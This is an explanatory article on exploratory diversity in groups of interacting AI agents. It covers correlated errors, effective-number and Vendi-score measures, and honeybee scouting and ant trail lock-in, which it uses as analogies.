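# Preserving Exploratory Diversity in Populations of Interacting AI Agents

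## What is exploratory diversity in a population of AI agents?

Exploratory diversity is the degree to which the members of a group search different parts of the space of options. Biologists study it in bee colonies, where a few scouts look for new flowers while most foragers work the patches the colony already knows. Computer scientists now study it in groups of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions or produces work over several steps, alone or with others. A population is a set of agents that work on the same task or in the same environment and can affect one another. Many agents run on a large language model, which developers train first on a large amount of text and then on tasks and feedback. The trained model an agent runs on is its base model, and an operator can start any number of agents from the same one.

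Suppose a firm runs fifty agents that collect prices from online shops, all by the same method. Then the shops rebuild their sites, the method returns nothing, and each agent starts looking for a fix. Fifty agents may be far more likely than one to find a fix if they try many different things, but no more likely if they all try the same thing.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents, all running on the same model from the AI company Anthropic, write a compiler, a program that turns source code into processor instructions. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent took a different test and the work went well. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so the extra 15 agents added nothing. Carlini got them moving again,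 with the same base model, by letting an existing compiler handle a random share of the kernel's files, so that each agent met failures in different places.

Before the shops rebuilt their sites, the firm's agents were exploiting, which means using the best option known so far. Afterwards they had to explore, which means searching for options not yet known. The two compete for the same time and money, and exploration seems wasteful while the old method works. *SwarmResearch* (2026) describes a system for directing groups of coding agents that splits the two into separate jobs. "Explorers" each try one new idea and return a summary, while "Optimizers" make a run of small edits to a good solution. Several Explorers may start from the same solution, but only one Optimizer can work from it at a time. Even fifty Explorers could all have the same new idea, so exploration by individual agents does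 not guarantee exploratory diversity, which is a property of the population.

### What agents are, what they do, and whether it helps

People who call a group of agents diverse may mean that its members are built differently, that they behave differently, or that their differences help the group. These claims are easy to confuse.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's configuration by its base model, its prompt or persona (the standing instructions it works under), its decoding strategy (the rule for picking each next word from the model's probabilities) and the tools it can use. A population is homogeneous if all its agents have the same model, prompt and tools, and heterogeneous if they differ in at least one of these.

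Using different models in a population does not guarantee different results. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compares the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, run by run, on several optimisation tasks. On TSP-100, the rank correlations between pairs of models were between 0.38 and 0.50, so the models tended to do well and badly together. On MolQED, the correlations were negative, from −0.20 to −0.45. The mix of developers was the same on both tasks, so knowing the mix would not have been enough to predict the difference. Identical agents can also act differently. Decoding usually involves chance, and Carlini's identical agents did different work once they had different files to work from.

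Different behaviour may not be useful. In the firm's case, an agent that spends the morning redesigning the price database is behaving differently from the others but not helping with the task. *TIDE* (2026) tested agents that had to discover several problems in a workspace or a code repository. Parallel agents with no shared record kept finding the same conspicuous problems. The researchers then told every agent after the first to look for less obvious problems that the others were likely to miss. In the workspace setting, the group covered more problems but still did worse than one agent alone. In the repository setting, its results got worse.

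For a difference between agents to be useful, at least two conditions must hold. First, the agent must be able to carry out the unusual approach. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to seek several approaches to mathematics problems raised accuracy mainly on problems the model could solve by those other approaches. Second, the group must be able to tell a good result from a bad one, which *When Agents Disagree* (2026) treats as the bottleneck. If one of the fifty agents finds the fix but the operator adopts another agent's broken patch, the agents' diversity has not helped.

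### Three routes to uniformity

A shared objective is enough to make agents converge, because agents that start from the same place and work towards the same score will often rate the same next step as the best one. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two parallel agents that were improving software that reads XML files. Before either could see the other's attempt, both chose the same feature, wrote nearly the same change and got the same score. Within 13 minutes they had duplicated a second feature, although this time one agent had posted a claim to it in the shared notes. The other agent would have seen the claim only if it had reread the right note.

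In that first collision, both agents also gave a helper function the same name. Shared training might explain this better than a common goal does. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* argues that models built from similar data with similar techniques tend to have the same blind spots and habits of reasoning, so even a population of models from several companies can behave like copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to go wrong on the same cases, and more so when they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. The link with accuracy suggests that better models may not solve the problem.

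Shared information can reduce diversity later, during the work, because agents that read one another's notes and answers may settle on whatever is already there. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports experiments in which this effect can be seen separately from that of shared training. On hard multiple-choice questions, copies of one model agreed almost completely before any contact, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. On arithmetic problems, their agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78 after they exchanged answers.

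Agents should still talk to each other. When one of the firm's 50 agents finds the fix, the other 49 need to hear about it. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found that a team of agents with a shared directory solved as many tasks on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, as four times as many agents working alone. They also found that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress.

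An operator needs to know which route is responsible, because the remedies differ. Adding a second base model would probably have done little for Carlini's team of agents, because they all faced the same task and the same next bug.

### What uniformity costs

If each of the fifty agents has a 0.05 chance of finding the fix today and they search independently, all fifty fail with probability 0.95^50, about 0.08. The population therefore finds the fix with probability 1 − 0.95^50, about 0.92. If all fifty search identically, they succeed or fail together, so the population's probability of success is only 0.05. With ten independent teams of five identical agents, it is 1 − 0.95^10, about 0.40.

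The average agent does equally well in all these cases. Over many such mornings, an average of 2.5 of the fifty agents find the fix, whether or not they search alike. An operator who tracks only individual success rates will therefore not notice whether the chance that at least one agent finds the fix is 0.92 or 0.05.

A population can do better than independent search if its agents divide the work. If the fix is equally likely to be in any of twenty places, twenty agents that each pick a place at random will find it with probability 0.64, because some of them pick the same place. They are certain to find it if they divide the places among themselves. This is why Carlini's system used simple locks, with each agent claiming a task by writing a small text file before starting on it.

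Yang and colleagues put usefulness into a formula of the same form. K is the number of "effective channels", or sources of information that do not repeat one another, and α is the chance that a new channel provides relevant evidence that was still missing. In their model, the uncertainty left after K channels is at most (1 − α)^K of the initial uncertainty. Adding agents that repeat the others does not raise K, and adding agents that differ in irrelevant ways may raise K but achieves very little because α is close to zero.

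The coverage calculation suits cases where one success is enough. Often agents produce estimates or votes instead. The fifty agents might each judge how risky a proposed fix is, and the operator might go by the average. The average of N independent estimates, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/N. If every pair of estimates has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger, σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. To find how many independent estimates would be equally good, one sets this equal to σ² divided by an effective number, and gets

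effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, who worked on surveys in which people from the same cluster tend to give similar answers. With r = 0.5, 16 agents count as 16/8.5, or about 1.9, and 50 agents count as 1.96. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which here is 2, however many agents the operator adds.

Models' errors can be correlated enough to greatly reduce the benefit of using several judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent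 voters with the same individual error patterns. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven. The formula behind the 2.2 figure assumes that all pairs of judges are equally correlated, but a second method without that assumption gave almost the same number. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes another panel, in which ten judges had a lower mean error correlation of 0.21 but were still equivalent to only 3.5 independent judges.

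The effective number applies to averages, and using it to calculate coverage gives wrong answers. Suppose that on half of all mornings the fifty agents copy a single search, and on the other half they search independently. Their successes then have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, which gives an effective number of about 2. But this population finds the fix with probability 0.49, while two independent searchers would find it with probability 0.10.

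### Counting distinct items with the Vendi score

Both calculations require either chances of success or a record of past errors, which an operator may not have when a method has only just failed. The Vendi score requires only the agents' outputs and a way to measure how similar any two outputs are. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers express a habitat's diversity as an effective number of species.

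The user chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for wholly different ones. The similarities between all n items form a matrix K. The n eigenvalues λ of K/n add up to 1, and each is roughly the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. The score is the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ λ log λ). It is n when the items have nothing in common and 1 when they are all the same.

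Friedman and Dieng illustrate it with coloured shapes. Two items have similarity 1 if they share both shape and colour, 0.5 if they share one of the two, and 0 if they share neither. A few very small sets give these values:

| Items | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Two red circles | 1, 0 | 1.00 |
| Red circle, red square | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Red circle, blue square | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.00 |
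| Two red circles, one blue square | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.89 |

The set in the last row contains two distinct items but scores below 2 because one is more common than the other. This matters for exploration because a rare attempt may be the one that succeeds. If 49 of the fifty agents try one fix and the other agent tries something entirely different, the score is only 1.10. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers variants with an adjustable order, where low orders give more weight to rare items. At order 0.1, the same fifty attempts score about 1.8.

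No version of the score measures quality. Fifty useless fixes would get a perfect 50 if they were unrelated to one another. Friedman and Dieng say users should pair the score with a separate measure of quality.

Measured diversity also depends heavily on the similarity function. For written work, researchers commonly compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Chen, Tong and colleagues scored research proposals from groups of agents this way in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), and the Vendi score matched the judgement of five experts in 87% of comparisons.

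That is reassuring for research proposals, where a different idea usually means different words. Lee and colleagues found such measures much less reliable in mathematics. They asked people with engineering degrees whether two correct solutions to a problem used the same approach, then compared the answers with two common measures, one based on overlapping word pairs and one on embeddings. Both measures sometimes rated different approaches as similar and matching approaches as different. Solutions to the same problem share most of their text because they restate the question and present the answer in similar ways, so a change of method may alter only a few lines. A light rewording, such as moving the terms of an equation to one side, could make two solutions with the same method score as further apart than two with different methods. The measures could separate sets with one approach from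 sets with several, but were much worse at separating sets with two approaches from sets with three.

A population could therefore look varied while reporting the same fix in fifty different wordings. Lee and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small model with rewards for varied wording as well as correct answers. The wording stayed varied, but the average number of distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.52.

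One way around the problem is to ignore the agents' prose and compare what they did. *Ask on Demand* (2026) records which resources each agent opened, such as product pages in a simulated shop. To calculate the distance between two agents, it divides the number of resources both opened by the number at least one opened, then subtracts the result from 1. If one agent opened pages 1, 2 and 3 and another opened pages 2, 3 and 4, they share two pages out of four and their distance is 0.5. It also measures team coverage, the number of different resources the whole team opened, which is four in this example. Greater distance does not always mean greater coverage. Two agents that open one different page each have the maximum distance of 1 but cover only two pages, while two that open a hundred each and share fifty have a distance of about 0.67 and cover 150. Neither measure captures the agents'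 reasons for opening a page, which may be quite different even when they open the same one.

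## How do bee and ant colonies keep some members exploring?

A honeybee colony regularly faces the same problem as the firm whose price-collecting agents lost their method. A field of flowers that fed the colony last week stops producing nectar, and other flowers open elsewhere. The colony has thousands of workers, all daughters of one queen, and none of them directs the others. Even so, its scouts search for new flowers while the known ones still produce nectar.

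### Scouts, recruits and the waggle dance

A scout is a forager that searches on its own, and a recruit is one that follows a nestmate's signal to a location. The best-known signal is the waggle dance, which a bee performs on the comb after finding good food. *Neuroethology of the Waggle Dance* describes how the dance works. The bee runs in a nearly straight line while shaking her body, circles back to where she began and runs again. On the vertical comb, the angle between her run and straight up matches the angle between the directions of the food and the sun. A longer run means the food is farther away. For food near the hive, bees use a shorter version, the round dance. Bees that follow the dancer closely can then fly to a place they have never visited.

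Dances also steer the colony towards the better flowers without any bee needing to compare two patches. Each forager usually inspects only one (Lemanski, Cook and colleagues, 2021, *The effect of individual learning on collective foraging in honey bees*). The richer the patch, the longer and more vigorously she dances, and the more recruits she draws. Recruits may also dance when they return, so a small difference in sugar can become a large difference in the number of bees at each patch. *When do honeybee foragers rely on dances?* reports that dances were crucial for getting foragers to new places, but that in many situations other contacts between bees did at least as much to guide them to food.

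Scouts normally make up 5% to 35% of foragers, according to Mattila and Seeley (2010), *Does a polyandrous honeybee queen improve through patriline diversity the activity*. Cook, Mosqueiro and colleagues (2018), in *Individual differences in learning and biogenic amine levels influence the behavioural division*, link the 5% figure to times when food is plentiful and the 35% figure to times when it is scarcer. A colony therefore explores more when its known food is poor, which is also when it gives up the least food by exploring.

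These figures are rough, and *Search Behavior of Individual Foragers Involves Neurotransmitter Systems Characteristic for Social Scouting* gives 5% to 25%. Researchers have to infer which bees are scouts from their behavior. Cook and colleagues moved each hive overnight to an unfamiliar place and counted the bees that left the next morning and stayed out for at least ten minutes. Mattila and Seeley moved hives in a similar way but counted only bees that came back with food, which leaves out every scout that found nothing.

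### Why some bees scout

Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *Molecular Determinants of Scouting Behavior in Honey Bees*, found that some bees were consistently more inclined to scout than others, whether the colony needed food or a new nest site. They also found thousands of differences in gene activity between the brains of scouts and those of other foragers, according to the University of Illinois (2012).

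Scouting might either cause such differences or result from them, so the researchers used drugs to alter bees' brain chemistry. Glutamate and octopamine, two chemicals that carry signals in the brain, increased scouting among bees that had not scouted before. Blocking dopamine, another such chemical, reduced scouting. Live Science's *Thrill-Seeking Bees Reveal Link to Human Personality* puts the increase at 7% to 13%. Brain chemistry therefore affects scouting, but even at the higher figure, 87 bees in 100 did not scout.

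Scouts and recruits also learn differently. Latent inhibition is a slowness to learn that something brings a reward after meeting it many times without one. A person who has walked past a closed shop every day for a year, and fails to notice when it opens, shows something like it. Cook and colleagues tested foragers for it by strapping them into small harnesses and blowing an odour at each bee forty times without giving her any food. They then presented that odour and a new one four times each, always followed by sugar, and counted how often the bee stuck out her tongue before the sugar came. Each bee's score was

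latent inhibition = (responses to the new odour + 1) / (responses to the familiar odour + 1).

A bee that responds three times to the new odour and once to the familiar one scores 4/2, or 2. A bee that learns both equally well scores 1. The median scout scored 2 and the median recruit scored 1. Scouts scored higher because they were slower to learn the familiar odour; both groups learned the new one at about the same rate. Cook and colleagues suggest that scouting may come more from ignoring what was not rewarded before than from a liking for novelty.

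Researchers caught these bees after they had already been foraging, so a morning of scouting could have changed how a bee learned. But experience is unlikely to explain everything. *A Multiscale Review of Behavioral Variation in Collective Foraging Behavior* (Lemanski, Cook and colleagues, 2019) describes breeding experiments in which researchers mated queens and males with similar scores, and the resulting workers tended to score like their parents.

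The evidence on brain chemistry is weaker. Cook and colleagues measured four signalling chemicals in the brains of 28 scouts and 28 recruits and found that only tyramine differed, with higher levels in scouts. With four comparisons, a p-value of 0.039 is weak evidence by itself, and bees that had been through the odour test differed in octopamine instead. Genetics gives tyramine some further support, because a region of the genome strongly linked to latent inhibition contains the gene for a tyramine receptor. However, the 2019 review notes that other genes in the region could be responsible.

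A worker's father also influences whether she becomes a scout. A honeybee queen mates with 6 to 20 males on average and uses sperm from many of them every day, so a hive contains many patrilines, groups of workers with the same mother and father. Earlier studies disagreed about whether scouting runs in patrilines. Mattila and Seeley identified the fathers of 75 successful scouts in each of six colonies and compared them with those of a sample from the whole colony. In five colonies, one to three patrilines supplied far more scouts than their size predicted, and together they accounted for an average of 44% of the scouts. One patriline supplied 16 scouts when its size predicted three. No patriline was overrepresented in this way in the sixth colony, which may explain why the earlier studies disagreed.

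Of the 21 patrilines (groups of workers with the same father) that had unusually high proportions of scouts or foragers, only four had high proportions of both. The inclination to scout therefore seems to be separate from the inclination to forage.

### Colonies with one father and with many

If only a few patrilines produce many scouts, a colony whose workers all share one father will probably lack such a patriline. Mattila and Seeley inseminated each of six queens with sperm from 14 to 16 males, producing about ninety patrilines, of which 12 were rich in scouts. If every father has a 12/90 chance of producing a scout-rich patriline, a colony with one father has a 0.13 chance of containing one, and a colony with fifteen fathers has a chance of 1 − (78/90)^15, or about 0.88. This calculation oversimplifies by treating a relative measure as a fixed trait of the father, but it shows how a colony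 can obtain a rare type of worker without any way of selecting for it.

*Genetic Diversity May Be the Key to New Honey Bee Colony Success* (Mattila and Seeley, 2007) compares colonies whose workers have many fathers with colonies whose workers have only one. Twelve queens had received sperm from 15 males each, and nine from one male each (Cornell University, *Genetic diversity in honeybee colonies boosts productivity*, 2007). The researchers prompted the colonies to swarm in early June, so that each had to build a nest, fill it with food and raise new workers all at once. Both kinds of colony began with similar numbers of workers. After two weeks, the genetically diverse colonies had built 30% more comb and stored 39% more food, and their foraging rates were 27% to 78% higher.

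The gap then widened, and by the end of the summer the diverse colonies had five times as many bees. All the single-father colonies had starved by December, while about a quarter of the diverse ones survived their first year, close to the area's normal rate of about 20% for new colonies. Ordinary honeybee colonies already have many fathers, so the experiment measured the harm from removing diversity and doesn't show that adding more would help.

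The genetically diverse honeybee colonies also gained weight faster during the short periods when nectar was abundant, which suggested that they were quicker to find food or to send bees to it. To find out why, Mattila, Burke and Seeley (2008), in *Genetic diversity within honeybee colonies increases signal production by waggle-dancing foragers*, watched the dances in three pairs of colonies. In each pair, one queen had been inseminated by 15 males and the other by a single male. The diverse colonies produced 36% more waggle dances a day, with 62% more runs in each dance, or roughly 2.2 times as many runs in total. Their dancers also advertised food that was farther away. Before foraging began each morning, their workers exchanged 91% more shaking signals, in which one bee grips and shakes another.

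More dancing could come from better scouting or from having more foragers with something to report. The 2010 experiment tried to isolate the scouts' part. Mattila and Seeley put about 3,500 workers from each colony into a glass-walled hive and moved the hives in pairs, one diverse and one uniform, to an unfamiliar site, so everything a colony learned on the first morning had to come from scouts. On a later day, at another unfamiliar site, they let foragers leave but caught them as they returned, so that none could recruit others. The breeder who supplied the queens did not reveal which colonies were diverse until the observations were over. The averages for the six pairs are below, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if diversity had no effect.

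| Measure | Many fathers | One father | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes until ten food finds had been danced | 149 | 156 | 0.82 |
| Waggle runs in each of those early dances | 23 | 9 | 0.03 |
| Dances counted over the day | 129 | 124 | 0.92 |
| Farthest food site advertised (km) | 6.8 | 4.1 | 0.04 |
| Successful scouts returning per minute | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Nectar carried by a successful scout (microlitres) | 4.7 | 3.9 | 0.42 |

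Successful scouts from the diverse colonies came back at a higher rate, advertised each find for longer and, by the evening, had reached sites farther away, but these colonies did not find food any sooner. Much of the measured benefit therefore came from telling nestmates about discoveries, so the 27 to 78% advantage in foraging does not measure exploration alone. The rare patrilines may also have mattered. Among the six diverse colonies, those with more scout-rich patrilines danced more, although six is a small sample for a correlation.

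The same experiment also found that the diverse colonies all spread their foraging over similar distances, whereas the uniform ones differed greatly. One searched far and wide, and another stayed close to home. A colony with a single father depends on that father's traits, which may or may not suit the season. This pattern is closer to the case of an operator who cannot know which agent will be needed.

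### Varied thresholds and steadier nests

Mixed parentage also helps colonies with work that involves no searching. Jones and colleagues (2004), in *Honey bee nest thermoregulation*, compared colonies with several fathers to colonies with one, and found that the temperature around the developing young tended to be steadier in the colonies with several. Workers cool the nest by fanning their wings. The temperature at which a worker starts to fan, her response threshold, differs between patrilines (groups of workers with the same father).

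Suppose a nest has a hundred fanning bees that all start at 36°C. At 35.9°C none of them fans, and at 36.1°C all of them do, so the nest may cool too far before they all stop. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 35°C and 37°C, ten more bees start fanning with each 0.2°C rise, and the amount of fanning changes with the need for cooling. Jones and colleagues conclude that varied thresholds prevent the colony from overreacting in this way, and describe this as one reason for the steadier temperature, but not the only one.

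Diversity among the fanning bees is useful because it makes the colony's response gradual rather than all-or-nothing. These bees all do the same job and discover nothing, but similar diversity among foragers could regulate exploration. If foragers gave up on a failing patch at different points, a few would leave early to search while most were still collecting, and more would follow as the patch got worse. The temperature experiment did not test this, but such a pattern would fit the rise in the share of scouts when food is scarce.

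### Different learners in one hive

Bees with different habits also influence each other, so a colony's behaviour need not be the average of its members'. Cook, Lemanski and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Individual learning phenotypes drive collective behavior* by breeding bees for latent inhibition. They tested queens and males, then used artificial insemination to cross high scorers with high scorers and low scorers with low scorers. The workers resembled their parents in this trait, even when they spent their adult lives in a hive with other kinds of bee.

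The team then set up 24 small colonies of four kinds, six of each kind, with about 1,300 bees of the same age in each colony. "High" colonies had 650 bees from high-scoring parents, "low" colonies had 650 from low-scoring parents, and mixed colonies had 325 of each. Ordinary bees made up the other half of these colonies, because 650 bees are too few to forage normally. The six control colonies had only ordinary bees.

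Each colony foraged in a large outdoor cage. On the first day, the bees learned to visit one feeder of sugar water. On each of the next three days, they could choose between that feeder and a new one with a different colour and smell but the same concentration of sugar. The researchers counted 6,172 visits. Low colonies and control colonies divided their visits evenly between familiar and new feeders, while high colonies preferred the familiar feeder.

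In the mixed colonies, both the low-scoring bees and the ordinary bees that lived with them went mainly to the familiar feeder. If every bee had kept her own habits, the low-scoring bees would have continued to divide their visits. Bees that tried the new feeder were also less likely to return to it in the mixed colonies than in the others. The researchers bred new lines the following year, set up six more mixed colonies and saw the same shift.

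In that second year they also filmed the bees' dances. Low-scoring bees danced more often than the others and followed more dances, but their own dances attracted fewer followers. High-scoring bees danced faster, at 0.59 turns a second compared with 0.52. Cook and colleagues conclude that the high-scoring bees' livelier dances drew the low-scoring bees to the familiar feeder.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect and much weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. The ordinary bees danced about as fast as the high-scoring ones, at 0.62 turns a second. The researchers found no clear sign that low-scoring bees preferentially followed high-scoring dancers, and they did not stop the high-scoring bees from dancing to see whether the low-scoring bees would go back to dividing their visits. The shift did not harm the colonies here, because all the feeders had the same sugar.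 If a new feeder had been richer, a mixed colony might have been slower than a low colony to use it.

Scouts had the higher scores in the 2018 comparison, yet in the cages, colonies of high-scoring bees stuck to the feeder they knew. Cook and colleagues point out that "familiar" meant different things in the two experiments. High-scoring bees ignored the familiar odour in the laboratory, which had never brought any food, but kept going back to the familiar feeder in the cage, which always had. On this account, a high score reflects close attention to whatever has brought food, which could keep a bee at her flowers while they last and send her off to search once they fail.

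Results from reversal learning, in which an animal has to notice that a signal has changed its meaning, fit even less well with the idea that scouts are simply bees with high latent inhibition. Such bees tend to be poor at reversal learning, according to the 2019 review by Lemanski and colleagues. Yet in an earlier experiment, scouts were faster than recruits to learn that an odour that had signalled punishment now signalled food. The tests differed in their details, so the findings may not conflict, but a bee's performance on a learning test in a harness is a poor guide to the job she will do.

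### How many scouts are enough?

Lemanski and colleagues simulated how the share of scouts affects a colony's harvest. Each colony had 100 foragers, including 10 to 90 scouts. Three patches of flowers lay at equal distances from the hive, and a load from a patch was worth one, two or three units of food. Scouts flew in random directions. A scout that found food danced with a probability of 0.33, 0.66 or 0.99, depending on the quality of the patch. Recruits waited in the hive until a dance sent them out, and could then dance themselves, though less readily. The researchers ran every combination of scout share and layout 150 times, simulating seven hours of foraging each time.

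Colonies with 30 scouts collected 29% more food on average than colonies with 70. They were also more selective, visiting the best patch 4.4 times as often as the worst, compared with 1.9 times for colonies with 70 scouts. In the model, scouts keep returning to whatever patch they find, while recruits mostly end up at the best patch because more bees dance for it. The best share of scouts was about 30% when the patches were spread around the hive and about 40% when they were side by side.

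The colonies with few scouts were no less reliable relative to their average harvest, which was 29% higher. The variance between runs was 54% higher, but the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, was only about 24% higher (√1.54 ≈ 1.24).

The figure of 30 to 40% depends heavily on the set-up. The simulated flowers never ran out or moved, so once the scouts had found all three patches there was nothing left to discover. A colony whose flowers fade needs scouts all season, and the model cannot predict how many. Its results on how food is distributed also conflict with earlier theory. The 2019 review describes models in which colonies do best with few scouts when food is concentrated in a few rich patches, and with more scouts when it is spread across many small, easily found patches.

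Lemanski and colleagues then tested some of the model's predictions on live bees, in a separate experiment that did not vary the number of scouts. They used four colonies bred for high latent inhibition and four bred for low, with ordinary bees again making up about half of each colony. Scouts tend to have high latent inhibition, so the researchers expected the high-inhibition colonies to behave like the simulated colonies with many scouts. Each colony foraged in a long tent with three feeders of different strengths, placed either close together in one corner or in separate corners. After two days the researchers switched the layouts.

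The experiment supported the prediction about choosing well. Low colonies strongly preferred the stronger feeders in both layouts, while high colonies showed a weak preference when the feeders were together and none when they were apart. The prediction about layout failed for half of the colonies. In the simulation, every colony did better with the patches close together. In the tents, the low colonies did too, but the high colonies made more visits and took more food when the feeders were apart. Lemanski and colleagues suggest that recruits who miss their target may find a neighbouring feeder when food is clumped, while a broad search works better when food is scattered.

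The tent results also differ from those of the 2020 cage experiment. High colonies made many more visits than low colonies in the cages, but fewer in the tents. This might be because the feeders were all equally strong in the cages and not in the tents, but it is hard to be sure with four colonies of each type in the tents.

Lemanski and colleagues call the two types of bee "finders" and "refiners" instead of "explorers" and "exploiters". Finders discover what is available, and refiners pick out the best of it by responding to many dances. The bees that do not scout do most of the colony's sorting of good finds from bad ones. A population of AI agents also has to tell good results from bad ones.

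### Trails and diversity in ants

Ants also recruit their nestmates, some by laying scent trails and others by leading one follower at a time. In many ant species, queens mate only once, which allows comparisons that are not possible in honeybees. Multiple mating seems to help at least some ants forage. Mattila and Seeley cite work on seed-collecting harvester ants as evidence that colonies with many fathers forage more actively.

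Saar and colleagues (2018) studied two species of harvester ant and found that genetic diversity within the colony was associated with better foraging in only one of them. Scent trails may be the reason, since ants that would search differently alone have little chance to do so while they all follow the same trail. If so, a population can contain real differences and get no benefit from them because its way of communicating overrides them, much as the low-scoring bees in mixed hives lost their even-handedness.

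Differences in behaviour can also be useful in the nest. Modlmeier and colleagues (2012) observed how workers of a small woodland ant, *Temnothorax longispinosus*, cared for the young and explored new objects. Colonies whose workers varied more in these two behaviours were more productive under the same laboratory conditions. The researchers did not assign workers to colonies, so thriving colonies may have been better able to support workers with different habits.

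### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Natural selection acts on the colony, as Lemanski and colleagues put it in their review, and this is partly why scouting survives in bees. A scout that flies all morning and finds nothing has done worse than any recruit, so if bees bred according to what each brought home, scouting might soon disappear. But the queen produces the next generation, and the whole colony either stores enough honey for the winter or starves. Developers who keep the AI agents with the best individual scores are selecting on individual performance instead, and could discard the agents that explore without noticing that the population needed them.

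Colonies therefore show that a population can keep different types of member, with no one in charge, when success depends on the group. They are a less direct guide to what happens when all the agents are the same. Even in a colony with one father, workers inherit different combinations of their mother's genes, and their average relatedness is 75%. Agents with the same base model, prompt and tools start out more alike than that, so the losses of the single-father colonies may understate the harm from uniformity.

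These experiments may also overstate how much varied searching helps a colony, because fathers affect much more than how their daughters search. Disease can hit genetically uniform colonies harder, which is why Mattila and Seeley medicated all their colonies in the 2010 experiment. The more stable nest temperature of diverse colonies may help their young develop. Some of the diverse colonies' advantage probably came from benefits like these, which have no obvious counterpart in a group of agents that write software or collect prices.

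Bees also communicate less precisely than AI agents can. A waggle dance gives only an approximate location, and recruits that miss it sometimes discover other flowers nearby. An agent can send the exact address of a file or the full text of a solution to every other agent at once. This saves work but removes the accidental exploration that an imprecise signal allows. Bees can easily judge what they find by tasting the sugar, but an agent may have no comparable test for a new research idea. It would then be risky to copy a colony's habit of sending more workers wherever the reports are most enthusiastic.

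Operators, however, can rewrite an agent's instructions in a minute, run the same population again with a different mix and compare the results. No colony can do this, and the mix of patrilines in a hive changes only as new workers replace old ones. The experiment with mixed hives suggests that operators should make the comparison with the agents working together. Low-scoring bees divided their visits evenly when they were among their own kind, and no one could have predicted from this how they would behave in a hive with high-scoring bees.

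## Why can groups that share information well get stuck when conditions change?

The bees in the mixed hives lost nothing by going back to a feeder they already knew, but the same habit can hurt an ant colony. Once a strong trail leads to one feeding place, most of the ants may keep using it after a better place or a shorter route has opened, though any of them could walk the other way. This is lock-in, in which a group's own signals keep it on an old choice after a better one has become available.

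### The double bridge

Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and their colleagues studied lock-in with a double bridge, a path between nest and food that splits into two branches and then rejoins. Argentine ants lay pheromone, a scent that other ants follow, as they walk. When both branches are the same length, the first ants choose at random, and a few more of them happen to take one branch than the other. The extra pheromone there attracts more ants, which add more pheromone, until the colony mainly uses that branch (Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues, 1997).

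When one of two branches is shorter, an ant colony usually settles on it, though no ant has compared them. Ants that take the short branch both ways get home first, so they have marked it twice before the ants on the long branch are back. *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989) named this effect. But if the short branch opens after the ants have marked the long one, they stay on the long one because its trail is already too strong.

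The usual formula for the ants' choices gives the probability that the next ant takes branch A:

P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n).

A and B are the amounts of pheromone on the two branches, measured by the number of past crossings. The constant k is the attraction of an unmarked branch, and the exponent n sets how sharply ants favour the stronger trail. *The Trail Less Traveled* (Lanan, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2012) gives fitted values of k = 20 and n = 2 for the Argentine ant.

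Suppose 100 ants have crossed A and none has crossed B, which has just opened. The next ant takes A with probability 120²/(120² + 20²), or 0.97. If n were 1, the probability would be 120/140, or 0.86. The table shows how the chance of trying B shrinks as the trail on A gets stronger.

| Past crossings on A | Chance of trying B, n = 1 | Chance of trying B, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
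| 10 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

After 1,000 crossings, about one ant in 2,600 tries the new branch. She leaves a little pheromone there, but the others have meanwhile renewed the trail on branch A thousands of times.

An exponent above 1 also tends to enlarge a majority. With n = 2, once the trails are strong enough for k to be negligible, a branch with 60% of the pheromone attracts the next ant with probability 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or 0.69. Its share therefore tends to grow until nearly every ant is on it. With n = 1, the probability is 0.60, and the share has no tendency to grow.

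Honeybees seem to respond more proportionally. A recruit does not compare dancers for different patches, so a patch with 60% of the dancing gets roughly 60% of the recruits. Lanan and colleagues knew of no report of honeybees crowding onto one of several identical feeders, as ants do. They also simulated ants with four identical feeders and scored how unevenly the ants spread out, from 0 (an even split) to 1 (all at one feeder). With k = 0, the median score was 0.03 for n = 1, 0.60 for n = 2 and 0.84 for n = 3. With the Argentine ant's values, the score was again only 0.03, because the simulated ants laid too little pheromone to outweigh k. The score rose as the researchers added foragers and the trails got stronger.

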